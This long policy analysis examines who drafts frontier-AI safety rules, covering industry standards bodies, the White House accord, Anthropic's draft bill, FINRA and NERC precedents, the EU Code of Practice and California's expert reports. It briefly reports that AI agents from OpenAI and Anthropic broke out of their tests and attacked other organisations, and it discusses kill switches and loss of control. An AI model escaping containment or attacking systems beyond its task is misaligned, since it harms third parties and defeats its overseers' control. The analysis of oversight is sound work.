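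The people under consideration came from both parties and from outside the companies. Candidates for chief executive included Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI and had said that "there will not be an FDA for AI". Beth Barnes, who founded the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Christiano advises the government's testing center and also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. His candidacy illustrates how few experts have no connection to the companies. The working group had reportedly not yet approached everyone on the list.

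Without government involvement, the plan keeps FINRA's funding model but loses most of what makes FINRA effective. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the SEC can reject or change its rules. Nobody would have to join the Standards Authority, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its standards. Competitors that agree among themselves on conditions for releasing products also risk antitrust liability, which is a practical reason to have a public supervisor.

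Membership is also a problem. According to 李, Meta and many open-model developers would probably not face assessment in the first round, though the standards might apply to them once their models were capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little part in writing the standards. If these developers stay outside the authority, they will have little reason to accept its standards. By early December the three companies had apparently not announced a launch.

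### The White House accord

Five days after the report on the Standards Authority, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that covers some of the same ground. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

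Each company committed to four steps: monitoring its models' capabilities and behaviour, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, having an outside auditor or evaluator check it independently, and putting a committee of independent directors in charge of the reports. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a further commitment to meet regularly and develop standards, and a passage that leaves open whether the four steps should become law.

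Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies agreed to hire auditors, but according to Mondaq's legal commentary, the accord doesn't specify what an auditor must test, creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies.

On 3 December administration officials and the companies added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. This timetable is much faster than Congress, but an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards it is supposed to meet.

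The accord may have some legal effect despite its wording. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company for breaking its public promises. Developers that never signed the accord would not face this risk under it. Cato considers the accord a promising step, partly because companies can choose auditors without government licences. But it also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", what penalties would follow, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

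The FTC route also gives the president a good deal of control. He signed the accord, and after *Slaughter* he can dismiss the commissioners who would decide whether to enforce it. A company that the White House favours might escape a case that another would face for the same failure.

### An independent board, and when a private text binds anyone

Gadinis thinks auditors need a written standard and that neither the companies nor a federal official should write it. He would follow the way international accounting standards developed. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write them, and for about 25 years it was, in his word, a "club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the founders replaced it with a board whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did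 not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators from several jurisdictions gained a veto over appointments, but no power over the text. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

This model is attractive for AI because a president could object to nominees but could not dictate requirements. If several governments shared the veto, no single one could fill the board with its friends. However, accounting had a large profession with shared methods before 1973, and companies published accounts every year that investors could compare. Evaluators of AI models still disagree about how to detect some of the most dangerous capabilities. An independent board would remove much of the commercial pressure on the drafters, but it would have to rely on current or former employees of the companies for the missing science.

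The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions among politicians, officials, executives and academics, drafted the Dumfries House Principles. No legislature has given the foundation power over AI companies, so its principles can bind only those who choose to adopt them.

A voluntary text can still become binding. A developer can promise to follow it in a contract with a customer or an insurer, or make the promise publicly and risk an FTC case if it breaks the promise. If a model causes harm, a court might treat a widely accepted standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, a possibility Cato raises for the accord. Cato adds that courts would have to decide this, so a company might not learn what the standard requires until after an accident. A legislature can also write the text into law or order an agency to enforce it.

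Hassabis's body would eventually bind every frontier developer in the American market, but only if Congress or an agency with the necessary powers made its tests compulsory. The Standards Authority could at most hold its own members to a contract. The accord covers six companies, and only through their promises. A board on Gadinis's model would bind developers once regulators or legislatures required them to follow its standards, as governments did in accounting. For now, the concrete obligations are in state law, as Tam observed in *United States* in late November.

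### Companies that write bills

A company that wants a binding rule can also draft the statute and look for a legislator to introduce it. In June 2026, OpenAI published a policy blueprint and Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic then turned its framework into a bill and showed it to members of Congress. The public learned of the draft on 16 October, when Politico reported on it.

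The draft has much in common with the laws described earlier. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The framework behind the bill would limit these duties to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. They would have to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill within 72 hours of finding it.

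The dispute is mainly about when the government could stop a model. It could do so only if the harm was foreseeable, imminent and greater than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

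Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. This is right about the power to block a release, but slightly inaccurate about regulation as a whole, since the developer would still have to test the model and report incidents. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that the bill's thresholds mirror California's laws, including SB 53. But SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit what the government may do. They may be too high for deciding when the government can intervene, even if they are reasonable for planning.

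The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. Before a release, the government would usually know that a model can help with, say, a weapon, but have no evidence that anyone is about to use it that way. A judge could reasonably find that risk serious but not imminent. The FRONTIER Act also refers to imminent catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's draft is stricter about procedure. ARI's 72-hour order, which needs a court only for an extension, seems better suited to a fast-moving emergency.

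Anthropic has an obvious interest in the restriction. No judge had to approve the June export controls, and the clause on suspensions would probably make a similar order much harder to impose. The clause would also protect every other developer from arbitrary action, and a company that has suffered from a badly designed power may understand that power's faults better than anyone. Because the clause can serve Anthropic's interests and still have merit, it helps to know who wrote it.

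Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* argues that letting developers pay their evaluators creates a conflict of interest. The draft bill forbids payment that depends on the evaluation's outcome. That would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a good result, but an evaluator may still favor the developer in the hope of being hired again.

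The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This would presumably end Illinois's yearly audit, though the federal reviews would replace part of it. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its position is consistent only if its own bill is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

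The company replied that the bill represented proposals it had advocated openly since June, and that they were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The reply is fair about the general ideas, but drafting disputes are about wording, which the public had not seen. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes how the leak put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive. Mother Jones also points out that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

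Advocacy groups write bills too, as they did with SB 53. A legislator can change or reject a company's draft, so private authorship does not by itself undermine a statute's authority. But it gives the author an advantage, because busy staff tend to amend the text in front of them instead of starting again. Legislators could easily reduce that advantage by publishing any draft they receive, with its author's name, before they start working from it.

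### Private rules that already bind American companies

FINRA, the inspiration for both Hassabis's plan and the Standards Authority, took its present form in 2007, but the law behind it dates from 1938. Its staff and committees write rules, its board adopts them, and FINRA then sends most of them to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and decides whether they comply with securities law. The SEC can also add to, delete or change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on the board, though brokers' fees pay for most of the work. A brokerage that left FINRA to avoid a rule would have to give up most of its business with the public.

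Electricity is a closer analogy to frontier AI, since a failure at one company can harm people who never dealt with it. The body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began in 1968 with voluntary standards for keeping the grid running. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and the official investigation found that power companies had violated some of those standards. Congress responded in 2005 by making compliance compulsory, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007.

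Teams drawn largely from the industry still draft NERC's standards. Interested groups, mostly from the industry, vote on the text, an independent board adopts it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether to approve it. FERC can reject a standard, send it back or order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but it can't write the replacement itself.

Industry drafting can be slow, as NERC's record shows. After cold weather disabled power plants in Texas and the Southwest in 2011, investigators recommended better preparation for winter, but the industry at first relied on voluntary guidance. Another winter storm hit Texas in February 2021, when millions of people lost power and more than 200 died. The first compulsory federal standards specifically for cold-weather preparation took effect in 2023. NERC was only partly responsible, since Texas also required too little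 of its power plants, but the companies that would have to pay for winter protection had a large say in the standards.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private board of seven full-time members, writes the rules American companies use to report their profits. The SEC has the legal power to set accounting rules for public companies, but it has largely relied on private standard-setters and recognises FASB's standards as authoritative. The SEC doesn't approve each standard, though it can override them.

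Until 2002, FASB depended partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and the companies that used its standards. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced these contributions with compulsory fees on public companies. Industry still pays, but a company can no longer withhold its money if it dislikes a draft.

Compulsory fees do not stop companies from asking legislators to overrule the drafters. In the early 1990s FASB proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits, especially in technology. Companies lobbied Congress, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal. The board then let companies disclose the cost in a footnote instead, and did not require them to count options as an expense until 2004. The compulsory fees it received by then may have helped it resist pressure,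 but the Enron scandal had also made it much harder to defend accounting that inflated profits.

| Body | Who drafts | Who approves | Who may amend | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its staff, committees and board | SEC, for most rules | FINRA with SEC approval; the SEC on its own initiative | Brokers |
| NERC | Mostly industry teams, followed by a ballot and an independent board | FERC | NERC with FERC approval; FERC can order a revision but not write it | Electricity users, through charges that FERC approves |
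| FASB | Its own full-time board | The board itself; the SEC recognises its standards in general | FASB; the SEC can override it for public companies | Public companies, through compulsory fees |
| Horseracing authority, since December 2022 | Its committees and board | FTC | The authority with FTC approval; the FTC on its own initiative | The racing industry |

### How far Congress can delegate lawmaking to a private body

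The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is the youngest body in the table and the most useful example for AI, because it almost failed in court. It is a private non-profit that writes national rules on medication and track safety. Congress gave it its legal powers in 2020, after a series of horse deaths and doping scandals. Five of its nine directors come from outside the industry, so it already had the majority-independent board that Hassabis proposes.

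Under the original Act, the authority sent its rules to the FTC, which had to approve them if they were consistent with the Act and with certain other rules. The FTC could recommend changes but couldn't insist on them. It had no clear power to reject a rule just because it thought the rule was a bad idea.

Groups representing racehorse owners and trainers sued, and in November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the arrangement violated the Constitution. The court reasoned that only the government may exercise the government's power to make law, and that a private body may help only if it is subordinate to a public agency. Because the FTC could not overrule the authority, the authority had the final say on policy, regardless of who sat on its board.

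The best-known case on the private nondelegation doctrine is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court objected in particular to giving some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a revised scheme because officials had the final decision. Coal producers proposed prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

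Congress amended the horseracing law about six weeks after the ruling to let the FTC abolish, add to or modify the authority's rules. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new rule-making arrangement but still objected to the authority's power to investigate and punish people. In a separate case that year, the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. The Supreme Court sent the horseracing disputes back to the lower courts in June 2025 to reconsider, so the limits on private enforcement are less settled than those on private drafting.

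For AI, the doctrine would matter little while a scheme is voluntary, but it would apply once federal law required companies to obey. The Standards Authority can now write whatever its members agree to, and the accord's signatories can update their standards whenever they like. Under the second stage of Hassabis's plan, a failed test would keep a model off the American market, so a federal agency would almost certainly need real power over the protocol and a chance to review the result, even with an independent board.

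Congress could avoid some of the difficulty by copying a finished private standard into a statute, because legislators would then have adopted that text themselves. The constitutional objection would return if the statute required companies to follow whatever the private body wrote in future. Copying a fixed text is therefore legally safer but less useful for AI, because every improvement to a test would need another vote.

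The need for a supervising agency also brings back the problem of presidential control. Gadinis criticises a Treasury proposal for an AI version of FINRA because the body would report to an official whom the president can fire. The board he proposes would face a milder form of this problem if its standards became binding federal law. American regulators would then need the power to reject those standards, and a veto over appointments alone would probably not be enough.

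Congress can still choose how much a president could do through the supervising agency. In the FINRA and horseracing models, the agency can rewrite the private body's rules. In the electricity model, it can reject a standard and demand another, but the private body writes the text. The electricity model has not faced the same challenge in the Supreme Court, though it differs from the first horseracing law because FERC may reject a standard that it considers contrary to the public interest. This model would better protect an AI standards board from a president who wanted to dictate the text, but it would protect the public less if the board's members were slow or lenient.

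## Three temporary bodies that have drafted rules for frontier AI

Hassabis's standards body and the Standards Authority are still plans, but governments have already recruited outside experts three times to work on rules for frontier developers. The European Commission did so in 2024 to add detail to the AI Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California in 2024 and again in 2026. Only the European experts wrote the text of a rule. The Californian groups made recommendations, and legislators could choose which to adopt.

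| | EU Code of Practice | California working group | California panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the experts | European AI Office | Governor Newsom | Governor Newsom's administration |
| Who wrote the text | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | Three co-leads and other researchers | A state agency, with advice from four experts |
| Time taken | 283 days from first meeting to publication | 261 days from announcement to final report | 59 days from order to report |
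| How developers took part | Plenary meetings, written comments and separate workshops | Comments on a public draft | No formal channel in the order |
| Result | A voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way to comply | Recommendations, some of which entered SB 53 | Recommendations, with bills in draft |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out developers' duties on "systemic" risks in about a page. These duties include testing models, keeping them secure and reporting serious incidents. When the Act came into force in August 2024, nobody had written European technical standards that could supply the detail, so Article 56 gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, nine months to get codes of practice ready. Under the article, the office may invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics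 and other companies "may support the process".

The AI Office advertised for participants in July and held the first plenary on 30 September 2024, the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Nearly 1,000 people joined. The office divided the work among four groups, which dealt with transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures to reduce them, and companies' internal governance. It picked 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead the groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

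The chairs and vice-chairs were supposed to have no financial or other interests that could compromise their independence. Most of them worked at universities or non-profit research organisations. The office did not apply this rule to the other participants, as doing so would have excluded the companies it wanted to hear from.

The drafters published their first draft on 14 November, a little over six weeks after they started, and it still contained many open questions. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. After each draft, participants had two to four weeks to comment in writing, and the chairs held meetings to discuss the text. The comment period for the second draft included Christmas and New Year.

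The AI Office published the finished Code on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May, without first issuing another draft for general comment. Participants had last seen a public draft in March, so they waited four months to learn how the drafters had handled their objections. Developers had 23 days to study the final version before the Act's duties took effect on 2 August.

### How a voluntary code gains legal effect

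Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind every developer of a covered model. The Code has legal force because signatories can use it to show that they meet those duties. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, and the Commission decides whether those are adequate.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate for this purpose. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the fine, it must take into account the company's commitments under a code.

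A signatory is still in a weaker position than a company that follows an official European standard, because the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. The Act as passed in 2024 let the Commission give an approved code "general validity" throughout the EU by a separate legal act, which would have made the Code much more like a regulation.

Even without that step, the drafters had a lot of power. A company's lawyers can read the Act's single page on systemic risk in many ways, and the Code shows which reading the Commission will accept. Thirteen unelected people wrote that reading. Their authority came from the Parliament and member states that passed Article 56, the office that appointed them, and the two bodies that approved the Code.

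### Who had access to the drafters

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, and its German counterpart LobbyControl complained that large developers had privileged access to the drafting. In their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, they described separate workshops where developers could talk to the chairs and vice-chairs. Most other participants could only attend large online meetings, where they typed questions and voted on other people's. They also criticised the Commission for hiring outside consultants with business interests in the AI market.

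Nobody disputes that the workshops took place. The Commission announced them at the start, explained that the Code was mainly for developers, and promised to share minutes with everyone in the plenary. Article 56 also supported the Commission, because it puts developers ahead of other participants.

This is a good answer to a charge of secrecy but a weaker one to a charge of unequal access. Academics and campaigners can read in the minutes what a company said, but they can't object while the chairs are still making up their minds. Some private meetings were probably unavoidable, because the drafters needed to know what developers could do, and companies are unlikely to discuss their security measures in front of 1,000 people. The chairs could have given critics comparable time, but that would have put more strain on a timetable that the drafters couldn't keep anyway.

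It is harder to tell whether the access changed the text. The clause on outside evaluation is worth tracing through the drafts because California's legislators considered a similar requirement that summer and dropped it. The first draft asked developers in fairly general terms to let independent experts assess risks and safeguards. By the third draft, developers would have had to obtain an independent assessment before putting a model on the market, unless the model was sufficiently safe.

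The final Code still requires qualified outside evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searches early enough and finds no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its assessment. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days.

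So the clause survived despite the developers' access, although the second exception could apply widely while so few organisations can do the work. The developer also chooses the evaluator. As under SB 53, developers largely set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, so an outside evaluator may end up measuring a model against the company's own threshold.

The changes to the list of risks fit the complaint better. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over a model. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks that developers might consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final Code requires every signatory to the safety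 chapter to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which partly answers the protest.

Industry had pressed for a narrower list, but several of the chairs and vice-chairs had a background in catastrophic risk research and may have wanted one too, for their own reasons. The published drafts don't show which group's preference mattered more.

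### Who signed, and what became of the drafters

The list of signatories that the Commission published on 1 August 2025 had 26 names. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and many small companies that build nothing close to a frontier model. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright chapter. It therefore has to show another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

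Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories either. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the developers did not simply write the Code for themselves, though a company may also refuse because it expects to do better by arguing with the Commission on its own.

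The chairs and vice-chairs finished their work when the Code was published, and the AI Office took over interpreting and enforcing it. The office then set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to discuss how to apply the Code. Developers therefore still have a regular channel to the office, but the plenary in which everyone else took part has ended. Complaints about unequal access during the drafting apply at least as strongly to this arrangement.

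### California's working group after the veto

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and to be able to shut their models down. On the same day, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on a scientific analysis of frontier models' capabilities and risks (Governor of California, 2024).

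Three people led the group. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Jennifer Tour Chayes was a dean at Berkeley and had spent more than two decades at Microsoft. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

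Li also ran World Labs, an AI start-up that had just raised $230 million. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047. World Labs does not build the kind of model the bill targeted, so her interest was less direct than a job at OpenAI would have been. Still, the governor had just vetoed the bill when he put one of its best-known opponents in charge of finding an alternative.

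The group published a draft report on 18 March 2025, and the Governor of California (2025) invited academics, experts and other interested people to comment on it. Developers could comment too, and Anthropic publicly welcomed the draft within days. According to TIME, the group heard from more than 60 experts and evaluated the weak points of SB 1047. In the 53-page final version of 17 June, the group warned that AI without proper safeguards could cause "potentially irreversible harms" and that the chance to set up effective governance might not last.

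*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on empirical research, history and simulations to offer a framework for policymakers. It recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that independent outsiders evaluate the companies' claims. It does not include draft legal text or endorse a bill.

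Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was already working on a narrower bill, SB 53, and expanded it after the report came out. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The Governor of California (2025) presented the law as building on the group's recommendations, which is mostly fair. Besides its rules on published frameworks and risk summaries, SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks and requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

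The recommendation on outside evaluation fared worse. Legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. The audits would not have started for more than four years, so companies' need for more time to prepare is a weak argument for removing them.

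The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. It covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If nobody is hurt, a developer may not have to report an AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers.

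The working group had finished its job in June and had no say in any of this. A legislator could drop the part the companies disliked most and still truthfully claim the law was based on the experts' advice.

Some of its members stayed involved with the law. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined how California was carrying out SB 53. Marta Ziosi's 12 co-authors included Cuéllar and Scott Singer, one of the main writers of the 2025 report. Ziosi had been a vice-chair for the EU Code, and two of her fellow vice-chairs, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, had helped write the California report while the European drafting was still going on. Europe and California drew on a small circle of people, which spreads knowledge quickly but probably also means that ideas the circle overlooks will be missing from both texts.

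### Licensed verifiers and registered auditors

By September 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their tests and attacked other organisations, and a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Newsom first responded by signing two bills that prepare for outside checks.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under it, the state certifies independent verification organisations, much as the federal government would license them under the FRONTIER Act. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the two as a package. AB 1405 is broader, and its 2025 version set minimum standards for any AI audit that state law requires,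 whatever the subject, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

California's Government Operations Agency has to run both schemes. The legislature had considered a more elaborate arrangement for one of them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, one version of an auditing bill sponsored by the advocacy group Fathom would have had a state commission write two sets of standards. The minimum set would have covered compliance with existing law. The advanced set would have drawn on emerging best practice, and only specially qualified auditors, called verification organisations, could have applied it.

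Certifying verifiers does not by itself oblige a developer to hire one, or settle where a verifier would get the money and computing power for its tests. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI provided that access for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A small non-profit could hardly have paid that much, so without free access the investigation might have been much thinner.

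### A report in 59 days

On 18 September Newsom ordered a second round of expert advice. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and "national experts". It had to consider whether four measures were feasible and likely to work:

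- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers for regular audits;
- having such organisations verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

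The first three resemble parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The order also set dates for the new laws. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline for certifying them, and complete its first tasks on the auditor registry by 1 December.

The order contains no rules on conflicts of interest. It does not specify how many experts the agency should consult or who should choose them, and it does not require a public draft or a comment period. Apart from the experts, no one outside the state government, including developers, had a formal part in the process.

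Four experts advised the agency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes them as Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who later worked in the White House; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal government's AI Safety Institute.

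These short biographies leave out that Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private companies to regulate AI developers. SB 813's verification organisations closely resemble those companies. Hadfield is an obvious person to consult about them because few people have thought about the idea for longer, but she is unlikely to conclude that it was a mistake. The state could have addressed this by publishing her connections and adding a sceptic to the panel.

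It is slightly unclear who wrote the report. The governor's office says the agency developed it and describes the experts as advisers, which matches the order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* attributes the recommendations to the panel and refers to their co-authors. This matters to anyone judging the report by its authors' independence. If officials had final say over the text, it is the governor's policy, informed by expert advice, and the experts' reputations give it somewhat more weight than they should.

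### Who sets the standards and who picks the auditor

The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, the deadline, and Newsom presented it two days later. Its most important recommendation is that the state should set the baseline standards. The order had instead asked about verifying companies' documents against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate, which would have given private verifiers a large say in what counts as safe.

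Verifiers would still do much of the detailed drafting. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, these licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. Under SB 53 the developer designs its own tests, so the proposal would move that work from the company to the verifiers rather than to the government.

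The effect of that step depends on who hires the verifier. In October Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. According to CalMatters, the report recommends that the state license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also recommends that the state "consider" having officials, rather than companies, assign evaluations to auditors.

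Having the state assign verifiers is probably the better safeguard. Revoking a licence requires officials to prove that a verifier has become too lenient, which is difficult when the evidence is a test the verifier decided not to run. If officials assign the work, a verifier has much less reason to please the company. In practice, though, the state would need to know which organisations are good at which tests, and a developer would have to open its most valuable systems to people it did not choose. With only a few capable evaluators, officials might also have little choice. The proposal only says to "consider" assignment, which leaves others to solve these problems.

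Companies would keep paying under either arrangement. The report proposes a surcharge on the fees they pay auditors to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. If CalCompute gave evaluators computing power, they might in time depend less on developers, though CalCompute could not give them access to a company's unreleased models.

The recommended shutdown power is stronger than ARI's 72-hour order or the court-ordered suspensions in Anthropic's draft. California officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer would have to go to court to stop it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. After each shutdown, the Office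 of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance.

Several other recommendations would amend SB 53. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The report also goes beyond the four questions in the order, recommending that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research and that the state be able to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

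It covers only catastrophic risks, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. This makes it narrower than the EU Code, although its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors will make other harms easier to test for later.

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report advance the conversation on independent evaluation. Carnegie's website uses the same nickname for the Cuéllar who co-led the 2025 working group, so he is presumably the same man. If so, a former leader of the state's expert group now speaks for a company that the second report's proposals would regulate, about eighteen months after he completed the first report. This does not show that he favoured Anthropic while he worked on the first report.

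### From the report to a bill

The report's recommendations don't bind developers until the legislature acts. Newsom wanted it to act before he left office. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that in late November he said settling new AI rules "in the next 30 days" would be better than waiting five or six months for his successor.

Newsom had little time left. The legislature's two-year session ended on 30 November, and all pending bills died. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, said in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new members would meet for about two hours on 7 December to organise themselves, then adjourn until 4 January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office that day. Micheli thought Newsom was unlikely to get a special session before then.

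On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He didn't name them, but CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentions two relevant proposals. Senator Josh Becker wants to regulate the pace of AI development, and McNerney wants safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Newsom also said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws he expects to pass within months.

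Such an order can direct officials, but it can't impose the new duties on companies. It could still be useful, because if the legislature made outside verification compulsory in the spring, the state would not yet have certified anyone to do it, and under the September order it might only just have published the criteria. But officials who prepare early could spend months setting up a scheme that legislators then change.

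Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on". In November he promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and a real power to shut models down. His list covers most of the report's main headings but leaves out having the state assign auditors. Legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, and state assignment of auditors would be even easier to drop because the report only recommends that the state consider it.

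## Keeping drafters free of commercial interest

Newsom's order of September 2026 set no conflict-of-interest rules for California's expert advisers. The EU told its 13 drafters to have no interests that could compromise their independence, which is better but vague. Anyone who sets up a drafting body has to define forbidden ties more precisely, because many of the ties that matter don't involve a salary, and forbidding each one excludes some people who understand the subject.

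### Which interests a screen has to catch

Current pay is the easiest commercial interest to check. A safety engineer at Google DeepMind who drafts a testing rule is writing instructions for her own employer, and that conflict is obvious without a disclosure form.

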